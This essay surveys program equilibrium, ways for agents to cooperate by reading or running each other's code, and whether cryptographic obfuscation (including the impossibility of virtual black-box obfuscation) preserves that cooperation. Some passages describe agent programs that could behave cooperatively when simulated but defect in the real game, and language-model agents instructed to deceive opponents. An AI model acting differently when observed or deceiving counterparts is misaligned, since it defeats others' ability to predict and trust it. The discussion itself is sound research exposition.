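# Obfuscated agent code: letting a rival run an agent's policy without reading it

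## Sealed code, open code, and running a program without reading it

Program obfuscation is the branch of cryptography that studies how to rewrite a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can understand how it works. A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation, for example by bidding in an auction or haggling over a price. Game theorists have shown that agents with some access to each other's code can cooperate in situations where ordinary players cannot. But that access can also reveal an agent's limits, private data and mistakes to a competitor. If a rival could run an agent without being able to read its code, the rival might learn enough to cooperate but little that it could exploit. Whether cryptography can make this possible depends on what the rival needs to find out and what the owner needs to hide.

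An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it can face. Its *internals* are everything about how the program computes that policy, including its code, stored numbers, goals, shortcuts and errors. Two programs are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same output on every input. Such programs share a policy, but their internals may have little in common.

Agents of this kind already do business. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models bargain on behalf of about seventy people, and that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 within a week.

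### The program game

The standard test case for cooperation is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose, once, whether to cooperate or defect. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) describes two programmers who each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

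| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice scores one point more by defecting, whatever Bob does. She gets 3 instead of 2 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

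In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. The program receives the other players' programs as input and outputs a move, and the moves determine the payoffs as before. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. The analysis takes the standpoint of the people who submit the programs, so ordinary game theory applies to them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this approach sidesteps how an agent should itself learn or reason when it faces another agent that is trying to predict it.

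One very short program is enough to make cooperation stable. The literature calls it CliqueBot:

```
if other_program == my_program: cooperate
else: defect
```

A program can reconstruct its own text as it runs, using a standard technique called quining, so the first line simply compares two files. If Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Bob switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so Alice's program defects, and Bob gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. He can't get 3, because that requires Alice's program to cooperate. The same holds for Alice, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

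*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to earlier work by Howard and McAfee. The paper calls a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and CliqueBot meets this definition.

Tennenholtz used the same trick to prove a much more general result. Players can sustain any feasible payoffs in a program equilibrium, so long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold that player down to, which is 1 in the table above. These payoffs need not be fair. For example, Alice's program could always cooperate and Bob's could cooperate half the time, with each set to defect if the other's text differs from the agreed one. Alice would then average 1 and Bob 2.5, and neither could gain by switching programs.

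CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so two CliqueBots written in different encodings defect against each other, as Barasz and colleagues note. Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that real agents would match. If AI systems managed two charitable funds, for example, each system might well carry code specific to its own fund's causes. A match is even less likely for an agent that contains trade secrets, because no rival's code would contain the secrets its owner wants to hide. Later designs tolerate differences in the text by running the other program (simulation-based programs) or by proving something about its behaviour (proof-based programs).

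### Three states of an agent's code

So far each program has received the other's full text. Outside the theory, an agent's code can be sealed, open, or runnable but unreadable.

Nobody outside can inspect or run *sealed* code, so it can't help agents cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat the information each program gets about its opponent as a setting that a designer can vary. They prove that when the programs get no information, the outcomes of the program game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, provided players do not randomise over programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if Bob swaps a cooperating program for a defecting one, the input to Alice's program stays the same, so her program still cooperates and he collects 3 instead of 2. Sealed agents can still cooperate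 if they expect to meet again.

Anyone can read *open* code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call such programs open-source agents and extend the idea to human institutions, as when one company reads another's bylaws. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add the examples of smart contracts and of language models for which a human-written prompt serves as the program. For a long time this was only theory, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still described mutual code-reading as having "yet to find practical applications". Experiments have since begun. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submit strategies as Python programs that receive the opponent's source code, and the agents write programs that parse that code and adapt to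 it. These are laboratory games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which no participant has a business that depends on keeping its code private.

*Runnable but unreadable* code lies between sealed and open code. An outsider who cannot read an agent's code may still be able to run it many times on different inputs. Running another agent's program on a chosen input to see its output is *simulation*, and someone who can do only that has *query access* to the program. A company that keeps its agent on its own server and answers requests gives outsiders something close to query access, but the company sees every request and can refuse any of them. Obfuscation is meant for the harder case, in which the rival has the program and runs it on its own machine.

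The tool for that case is an *obfuscator*. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, informally describes it as a compiler that turns a program into a new one that has the same functionality but is "unintelligible" in some sense. Cryptographers have worked mainly with two such senses, virtual black-box obfuscation and indistinguishability obfuscation, which provide different amounts of secrecy.

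Promises of this kind hold against rivals with limited computing time, and they allow a tiny chance of failure. Three terms make these limits precise. The *security parameter*, usually written λ, is a number the designer chooses. *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* (Rosulek, 2021) compares it to a knob for tuning security to any desired level. A computation is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, such as λ² or λ³. A probability is *negligible* if, as λ grows, it eventually drops below 1/λ, 1/λ², and the inverse of every other polynomial in λ. The chance of guessing a λ-bit secret key in one try, 2<sup>−λ</sup>, is negligible, and at λ = 128 it is about 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

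### What the agent does and how it does it

A rival who reads an agent's code finds out its policy and its internals together, and either can do damage.

An agent that refuses to give in to a threat is worse off on that occasion, but a reputation for refusing brings fewer threats, so refusal can be better in the long run. Almost anyone who follows this rule would make an exception when the stakes are high enough. If a blackmailer could credibly threaten to flatten a city unless someone paid £50, it would be sensible to pay. The exception does little harm as long as enormous threats are hard to make and therefore rare. An agent does best if everyone believes that it never gives in, while it actually does so above some threshold. A blackmailer who learns the threshold and can easily exceed it needs only one threat to profit. The agent therefore has reason to keep the threshold secret, but publishing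 its source code would reveal it.

A rival will probably guess that some threshold exists, so secrecy mainly hides how high it is. This is still useful because a blackmailer who does not know the height may put a lot of resources into a threat that falls short of it.

Any agent that someone actually builds will have such a weakness, even if it approximates an ideal reasoner that would know which threats to refuse, because it will stop calculating after some number N of steps. A rival who knows N can construct a situation just complicated enough to make the agent's calculation go wrong, which limits the work of setting the trap. The agent's designer therefore has reason to hide even its limit on computing time.

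The threshold is part of the policy because it determines which threats the agent gives in to. A rival can find it without reading the code by running the agent on threats of different sizes. The number N is part of the agent's internals, though it affects the policy by causing bad decisions on certain inputs. A rival who doesn't know N has to search for those inputs, while one who does can choose them directly. Hiding the code therefore protects N far better than it protects the threshold.

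The owner of private information may refuse an inspection that would show the other side what it needs to know if it would also reveal something harmful to the owner. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but not if it had to guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if country 1 initially thought a strong army sufficiently unlikely, the result is a war that harms both sides.

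An army's strength is not a policy, so the parallel with code is loose, but an agent's owner faces the same problem, because disclosing the code reveals other information along with the agent's behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a commitment device that discloses private information only to a counterpart that has submitted the agreed device of its own. Obfuscation is instead meant to reveal the behaviour while hiding the rest.

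### A seller with a secret reserve price

For example, a seller agent has one item to sell, and offers are whole numbers from 1 to 1,024. The agent accepts any offer of at least 400 and rejects the rest. This threshold is its *reserve price*, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) calls a reservation price and also treats as hidden from the other side. The agent calculates the 400 from a private cost model, for example 310 paid to a supplier plus 90 for transport, storage and the smallest margin the owner will take.

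The agent's policy is to accept an offer if and only if it is at least 400. The cost model is part of the agent's internals. Another seller that pays its supplier 380 and adds 20 would have the same policy, so the two programs would be functionally equivalent even though one owner's supplier is much cheaper than the other's.

A buyer who learns the reserve price offers 400, and an owner who might have sold for 600 loses 200. A buyer who learns the cost model can harm the owner well beyond this sale, for instance by going straight to the supplier or by predicting how far the reserve will fall when transport gets cheaper.

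Erdogan and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a buyer hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs the ceiling to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned this figure would know how much more it could demand. Their experiments with language models suggest that revealing such figures does change behaviour, though not always for the worse. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, telling every agent the others' exact values and costs, instead of only their ranking, cut the total gains for Claude Opus 5.5 from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, and for Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%. In two-sided bargaining over a single item, the researchers scored an even split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. Full disclosure lowered Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17 and raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. These tests revealed both sides'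 figures, so they do not measure what a seller loses when only its own secret gets out.

An agent can leak a reserve price through what it says as well as through its code. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested language-model agents on tasks such as selling a used car for an owner who asks $15,000, would take $12,000, and has told the agent to keep the minimum quiet. The buyer asks for the lowest price and then applies pressure. Nine of the thirteen models tested were fairly good at turning such questions away without also refusing their owner's reasonable requests, but judges still flagged a leak in 12% of those models' runs on the main set of tasks and in 18% on tasks written later. An obfuscator would not have prevented these leaks, because it preserves a program's outputs, and the agents revealed the secrets in their outputs. The seller agent with the reserve of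 400 holds no conversation, so a buyer who runs it sees only acceptances and rejections.

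## How cooperation schemes use the other agent's code

Cooperation schemes use the other agent's program in different ways. Some compare its text, some prove statements about it, and some only run it. Whether two agents can cooperate when neither can read the other's code depends on which of these their scheme does.

### Comparing the text

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, is the simplest case of the method behind Tennenholtz's general result. That result is a *folk theorem*, a description of all the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium. The theorem relies on each player's *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds to them as well as possible. If Bob cooperates with probability b, Alice's best reply is to defect, and she averages 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b. This is lowest when Bob never cooperates, so Alice's minimax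 payoff is 1.

Cooper and colleagues also state the converse of the theorem, that every program equilibrium gives each player at least the minimax payoff, and that the players could produce its payoffs by randomising independently. The prisoner's dilemma shows why the first limit holds. Alice can always submit a program that defects whatever it receives, which earns her at least 1, so she would abandon any arrangement that gave her less. If she always cooperates and Bob cooperates half the time, she gets exactly 1, so she would switch to the defecting program if Bob defected any more often.

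Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, notes that Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. Fortnow's model allows general programs and discounts payoffs according to how long the programs compute. The discount matters little for programs that only compare two files, but a great deal for programs that run each other.

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that a single extra space is enough to break a text comparison of two programs. Looser checks can be worse. He recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

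Cryptographic obfuscators make random choices as they rewrite a program, so obfuscating the same CliqueBot twice almost certainly produces two different files, and the two agents defect against each other. Alice and Bob could avoid this by starting from the same program and using the same random choices, but then both would have the plain program, and obfuscation would hide it only from outsiders. Alice could instead obfuscate the program alone and give Bob the file to submit. The texts would match and her secrets would stay hidden, but Bob would be submitting an agent that he cannot read and that contains none of his own private information.

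### Proving what the other program will do

Barasz and colleagues used formal proofs instead of comparing source code. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If its axioms are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It also ignores differences in spacing, variable names and line order that don't change what can be proved about the opponent's output.

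Two FairBots that meet seem to be stuck in a circle, since each needs to know what the other will do. Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, gets them out. Take any statement P. If a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", the theorem guarantees that the system can prove P itself. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a consistent proof system of this kind cannot show in general that everything it proves is true. For two FairBots the argument runs as follows:

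1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. By its code, FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.
3. The opponent is also FairBot, so step 2 amounts to "if P has a proof, then P is true". A short inspection of the code is enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. Both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search for a proof forever. The mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches that stop at a fixed proof length, and showed that the bots still cooperate if the limits are long enough. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. A program that searches for a proof that its opponent defects, and defects if it finds one, would defect against its own copy by the same reasoning.

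Critch and two co-authors designed a relative of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a copy of itself, the two halves of that sentence are the same statement, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

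Obfuscation undermines all of these schemes because it makes it hard for FairBot to establish how its opponent's code works. FairBot could try to prove something about a hidden program in two obvious ways, but neither looks practical. The first is to run the program and record every step, since a complete record proves the output. But the opponent's run includes its own search through all proofs up to some length, and the record of that search is far longer than any proof within the limit. The second is to show that the file is an obfuscated FairBot, which requires the original program and the obfuscator's random choices, both of which the owner is hiding. FairBot defects when it finds no proof, so two obfuscated FairBots would get 1 each. The owner knows the original program and could attach a proof about it, ideally a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true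 without revealing anything else.

Cooper and colleagues raise the same difficulty for large neural networks, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about them even when all their parameters are public. Filan suggests treating the proof-based results as a model of agents that have good beliefs about one another, whether or not those beliefs are proven.

### Language models that read code

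A language model can read another agent's code and predict its behavior without proving the prediction correct. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests this with 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads a strategy's Python code and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. When the researchers removed comments and class names, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, answered 88.0% correctly. When they also replaced every name in the code with a random string, its accuracy fell to 84.2%. Some models lost more accuracy. Qwen 2.5 Coder, asked to answer without reasoning first, fell from 66.4% to 49.8%.

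The programs the paper calls obfuscated have scrambled names but keep the order of operations and every condition, so a reader can still follow the logic. A cryptographic obfuscator is meant to hide the logic too from any reader with limited computing time, so even a more capable model would not be expected to recover it. The result is better evidence that renaming variables does not protect code than that models could read properly hidden code.

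In the same paper, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs over ten rounds of play, and before each round an agent could read its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Deceptive agents did not do substantially better than the rest. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types spread. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

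The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Part of the reading may have moved to the language models that wrote the programs, since they could read the opponent's old program between rounds and write a response in advance. Another model judged that only 9.9% of programs written after the first round had no link to what the opponent had submitted before. The drop therefore doesn't show that the agents no longer needed readable code.

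Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, have agents write their policies as source code so that other agents can read them. An agent's policy is usually a neural network with millions of parameters, too many for another network to sensibly take as input. The parameters also describe behaviour poorly, because reordering a network's hidden units changes them without changing the policy. In their method, o4-mini reads the opponent's program, writes a reply to it, and revises the reply after test runs. The two sides then swap roles. In three small coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best joint outcome, with a combined score of 6 in one and 22 in another. In a harder task, where two agents must meet on a grid to pick up food, the average score swung widely and fell in the later stages, though some attempts came close to the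 best known score of about 0.554.

Both agents received the same payoff in the three small games and shared the rewards in the food task. Neither had a reason to hide anything, which is part of the paper's justification for open policies, so the paper offers little evidence about rivals. It does give a reason to expect that two ordinary neural-network agents would gain little from reading each other's parameters, even if those parameters were not obfuscated.

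### Running the other program

The simplest way to use a program without reading it is to run it and copy what it does. If two programs both do this, each run starts another and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removes the problem with a small random chance of stopping. The resulting program is the *ε-grounded FairBot*, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability that its owner chooses. If Alice and Bob both submit it, the following happens:

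1. Alice's program draws a random number. With probability ε, it cooperates at once without using Bob's program.
2. Otherwise it runs Bob's program, with Alice's program as the opponent, and waits for the answer.
3. Inside that simulation, Bob's program makes its own draw. With probability ε it cooperates, and otherwise it runs Alice's program in turn.
4. Sooner or later one of the runs stops and cooperates. Each waiting program copies the answer it receives, so "cooperate" passes back up the chain to Alice's real move.

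Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The chain of simulations replaces the earlier rounds.

Now suppose that Bob may submit any program he likes, and that his program cooperates with probability q when it faces Alice's bot. Alice's bot cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q, because it either stops at once or copies a run of Bob's program. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, Bob gains 2 if Alice cooperates and gains 1 more if he defects, so his average payoff is

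1 + 2p − q = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

When ε is below 1/2, Bob's expected payoff rises with q, so he does best to cooperate every time, which earns him 2. At exactly 1/2 his choice doesn't affect his payoff, and above 1/2 he does best to defect. The limit on ε depends on the game's payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the limit is 2/3.

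A small ε protects Alice against defectors but makes the programs run longer. When two such bots meet, a chain averages 1/ε runs, including the real one.

| ε | Bob's payoff if he always defects | Alice's payoff against him | Average runs when two bots meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 100 |

The calculation depends on Bob's program only through q, which is determined by the program's outputs, not its text. The scheme therefore works when Bob's program is obfuscated, and also when Alice's is, provided that each program receives a copy of its own file to pass on. Cooper and colleagues call a program *simulationist* if it uses its opponents only by running them, possibly on other programs of the same kind. Any such program treats two functionally equivalent opponents alike.

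Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler could recognise two ε-grounded bots, work out that the chain must end in cooperation, and skip the simulations. But the compiler would have to read both programs, so if they are obfuscated, someone has to run every nested simulation, and each one is slow. The calculation also assumes that Bob's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. If it could check a clock, or see how many programs were waiting on its answer, it might cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game. Alice could find such a check by reading the code, but if the code is obfuscated, she can only try to make every run look the same to Bob's program.

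Agents that use different schemes can also cooperate. Oesterheld proved in a 2022 note that FairBot, the ε-grounded bot and the program of Critch and his co-authors all cooperate with one another, and that PrudentBot cooperates with them too if ε is small enough. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The proof-based bots have to read the ε-grounded bot's code to cooperate with it. If its owner obfuscates that code, FairBot finds no proof and defects, and the ε-grounded bot then copies that defection with probability 1 − ε.

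The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid nested runs. Its first program cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This fails because the opponent receives CooperateBot as input and can run it on a meaningless input to find out that it ignores whom it is playing. Obfuscating CooperateBot would not prevent this. The second program replaces every call to itself in the opponent's code with "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code can still defect. Obfuscation would rule this out, and the author found that it fails even with open code, because two such programs defect against each other. The post also describes an opponent that defects if its simulations take more than a second. Simulations of obfuscated agents would be especially likely to exceed this limit.

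### Several players and shared coins

The ε-grounded bot handles one opponent. With two, it would have to run both, and each of those would run two more. The expected number of runs at each level is 2(1 − ε) times the number at the level above, so it grows whenever ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the chance of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% for ε = 0.1.

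One scheme makes all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one smaller than ε. If the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and ε is 0.1, the count is 2. A program with a count of zero plays its opening move. Any other program runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. In this example, it runs them once without the first number, which gives a count of 1, and once without the first two, which gives a count of 0. Each shortened list has a smaller count, so the process has to end. The program then treats the simulated moves as the history of a repeated game and chooses its own move accordingly.

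Many of the nested runs are identical. If the programs store and reuse results, three players with ε = 0.1 need about 27 different simulations on average, whereas without storage the expected running time is infinite.

With shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues recover nearly the whole folk theorem. These programs can sustain any payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimax payoff, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. This is close to what text comparison achieves, but the programs do not have to match.

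Simulationist programs can sustain fewer cooperative outcomes without shared random numbers. Each program must then pass its own private random numbers to the programs it simulates, so its prediction of an opponent can differ from what that opponent does. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can get 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, who enforces a split worth 9 each. Suppose that pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, depending on a private random number. The other two can each react with probability at most 3/4, and they react independently, so they often don't both hire the lawyer. Pirate 1 then averages at least 10.66, more than the 10 from cooperating, which gives a reason to defect. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulationist programs without shared randomness can keep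 all three pirates cooperating, provided that no program can punish by never halting.

The limit does not apply to games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's move. In these games, private random numbers are enough for the folk theorem to hold, again for payoffs strictly above the minimax. The prisoner's dilemma used here is one of them, because the other player's cooperation adds 2 to a player's payoff and the player's own defection adds 1, whatever the other does.

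As Cooper and colleagues describe it, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *joint simulation* gives the players a shared device that simulates their whole interaction, and the simulated players usually have such a device as well. It too makes the full folk theorem possible, and it should work with hidden code because it only needs to run the programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure scheme makes all programs at the same depth of nesting stop together. It also assumes that programs can observe each other's randomisation probabilities, which a rival would have to estimate from repeated runs if the program were obfuscated.

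### Private coins in a program nobody can read

One part of Cooper and colleagues' construction does look inside the other program. Players may have private random numbers as well as the shared list, and a program that acts on its private numbers can deviate in ways that a simulation will not reproduce. To discourage this, the construction runs each program so that if it reads the memory that holds its private numbers, the run returns a warning symbol instead of a move, and the other players can punish it. The construction checks for memory reads because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program's output depends on those numbers.

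Obfuscation would defeat this check. An obfuscated program will typically process all of its input in the same way, whether or not the original used it, so the check would flag honest and dishonest programs alike. The rest of this subsection is inferred from the construction, and Cooper and colleagues do not prove it.

One possible repair is to put the obfuscated program inside a short readable one that passes it only the shared numbers. Anyone could then see that the hidden part never receives private numbers. This works only if the machine running the program gives the hidden part no other source of randomness.

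The other is to run the opponent twice, with the same shared random numbers but different private ones, and to treat any difference between the outputs as a sign of private randomising. Cooper and colleagues use repeated runs for a related purpose, in a game where player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If sent, the money doubles, and player 2 either returns $4 and keeps $2 (the fair choice) or keeps all $6 (the greedy one). If player 2's program is greedy with probability g, and player 1 sends the money only when a simulation of that program is fair, player 2 averages (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars. This peaks at $2.25 when g = 1/4, compared with $2 when player 2 is always fair. If player 1 instead requires two independent simulations to be fair, the average becomes (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is highest at g = 0.

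Repeated runs are weaker than the memory check because they catch a deviation only if it happens during a test. Two runs of a program that defects 1% of the time give different outputs about 2% of the time. If the agreed move is always to cooperate, 100 runs would reveal a defection about 63% of the time. A player who deviates rarely also gains little, so imperfect detection may be enough in many games, but a folk theorem based on repeated runs would need its own proof. The tester also needs to draw the test numbers privately, because the opponent's program could recognise numbers from the shared list and deviate only outside tests.

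| Scheme | What it needs from the rival's program | Does it survive obfuscation? |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot and Tennenholtz's construction | Identical text | Only if both submit the same obfuscated file |
| FairBot, PrudentBot and other proof-based bots | Text that allows a short proof | Not unless the owner supplies a proof |
| Language models that read code | Source code with understandable logic | No, although they can cope with renamed variables |
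| ε-grounded FairBot | Being able to run it | Yes |
| Cooper and colleagues' bots, private random numbers | Being able to run it on chosen random numbers | Yes |
| Cooper and colleagues' bots, shared random numbers | The same, plus a record of which memory it reads | In part, because the memory check needs a replacement |
| Joint simulation | A shared device that can run it | Probably |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme | A shared device and visible randomisation probabilities | In part, because rivals would have to estimate the probabilities |

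## Virtual black-box obfuscation and why it is impossible in general

*Virtual black-box obfuscation*, or VBB, guarantees that an obfuscated file reveals only what its holder could find out by running it. Barak and colleagues defined it in a 2001 paper, expanded in 2012, and proved there that no obfuscator can provide it for every program. The attacker in their proof gives one program to another as input, as also happens in every program game.

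### The definition

Let O be an obfuscator and O(P) the file it produces from a program P. O is a VBB obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

1. O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
2. O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P.
3. For every efficient adversary A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P,

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S<sup>P</sup>(1<sup>|P|</sup>) = 1]| ≤ negl(|P|).

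A stands for any method that a rival might use to analyse the file. It reads O(P) and answers one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this seller's supplier charge less than 350?", with 1 for yes. S has to answer without the file. It knows only the size of P, written |P|, and it has query access to P, which the superscript marks. The function negl is negligible, so the two probabilities are almost equal when P is large. In words, whatever a rival can learn from the code, someone who can only run the program can learn almost as well. (This simulator has nothing to do with agents that simulate each other. Cryptographers use the word because S imitates the adversary's results.)

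A buyer with query access can find the seller agent's secret reserve of 400 among 1,024 possible values in ten queries, by halving the range each time, so VBB would not hide it. But no query distinguishes two sellers who arrive at that reserve from different costs. If their programs have the same size, S behaves identically with both, so A must behave almost identically too, and VBB would therefore hide the cost model.

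Barak and colleagues deliberately chose a weak guarantee, because proving it impossible also rules out every stronger one. If A could output a whole file instead of one bit, the definition would fail immediately, because A could copy out O(P), while someone with only query access to a complicated program usually can't write an equivalent one.

The definition also leaves running time visible. Anyone who holds the file can time the program on any input, so Barak and colleagues let S ask for the result after any chosen number of steps. An agent that stops calculating after N steps could reveal N through its running time. To hide N, its owner would have to make every run take equally long and pad the program so that its length revealed little about N.

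### Two programs that an obfuscator cannot hide together

The proof starts with two secret strings, α and β, each made of k random bits, and three small programs:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and a string of k zeros otherwise.
- D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.
- Z outputs k zeros on every input.

Suppose Bob receives two obfuscated files. One is D, and the other is either C or Z. He can find out which by running D on the other file, without reading any code. If the file is C, D always outputs 1, because obfuscation preserves outputs. If it is Z, D outputs 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>.

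Carol has only query access to the same two programs. She can try inputs on the unknown program, but unless she tries α she sees only zeros, whether the program is C or Z. She can also send D a program she wrote herself, but D outputs 1 only if that program maps α to β, and a program written without knowing the secrets does so with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>. After q queries, her chance of having seen anything but zeros is at most about q/2<sup>k</sup>. At k = 128, a billion queries a second for a hundred years would give her about 1 chance in 10<sup>20</sup>.

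VBB requires that someone in Carol's position can do almost as well as Bob. But Bob is nearly always right while Carol is nearly always guessing, so no obfuscator satisfies the definition for both programs at once. This holds however the obfuscator works, because Bob's file still computes the function and he can give it to another program. Carol has only a list of outputs, and she can't turn that into a program because the function is too hard to learn from queries.

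D cannot exist as described, because no program can tell in general whether another program will halt. In the proof by Barak and colleagues, D instead gives up after a fixed polynomial number of steps. This is enough because an obfuscator may slow C down only polynomially.

### Merging them into one program

The definition above covers only one program, and an owner usually releases only one, so Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program F. F takes an extra input bit and behaves like C if the bit is 0 and like D if it is 1. They combine Z and D into a program G in the same way.

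Bob now receives one obfuscated file, made from either F or G. He makes two copies, fixes the extra bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and runs the second copy on the first. The output is 1 if the file came from F and almost certainly 0 if it came from G. Querying F is equivalent to querying C and D separately, so Carol is no better off than before. This rules out VBB for ordinary programs, which accept inputs of any length.

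### Why circuits need an extra step

A *circuit* is a fixed network of logic gates that accepts inputs of only one length. Circuits are easier to obfuscate than general programs, so showing that even they can't be obfuscated is a stronger result. But Bob can't use his trick of running the file on a copy of itself, because a circuit's description is longer than the inputs it accepts.

Barak and colleagues get around this by changing D so that it can test a circuit of any size, one gate at a time. The new D contains a secret encryption key and offers three services. It gives out the bits of α in encrypted form. It takes two encrypted bits and the name of a logic gate, and returns the gate's result, also encrypted. And it takes k encrypted bits and returns α if they decrypt to β. With an obfuscated file in hand, Bob proceeds as follows:

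1. He asks D for the encrypted bits of α.
2. He takes the C half of the file apart into its gates. For each gate he sends D the two encrypted inputs and receives the encrypted result.
3. After the last gate he holds C's output on α, which is β, still encrypted. He sends it to D and gets α back.
4. He runs C on α and sees β. If the file had contained Z, he would have seen only zeros.

Carol can use all three services too, but she has no circuit to evaluate gate by gate. The encrypted bits of α don't help her, because the encryption stays secure even against someone who can use the gate service.

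The encryption needs *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The theorem doesn't have to assume that these exist, because anyone with an efficient VBB obfuscator could use it to build one. So if such an obfuscator existed, one-way functions would too, and the proof could use them to derive a contradiction.

A small addition makes the result much worse for the owner. Barak and colleagues add a third part to the program, which outputs the code of D and another secret string when it receives α. Once Bob has α, he can reconstruct the entire original source code in time roughly quadratic in the program's running time. Carol cannot distinguish even the extra secret string from random noise.

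### An agent that recognises its partners by a secret test

Barak and colleagues do not discuss games, but we can infer from their proof that one tempting kind of agent for a program game has the same structure as F.

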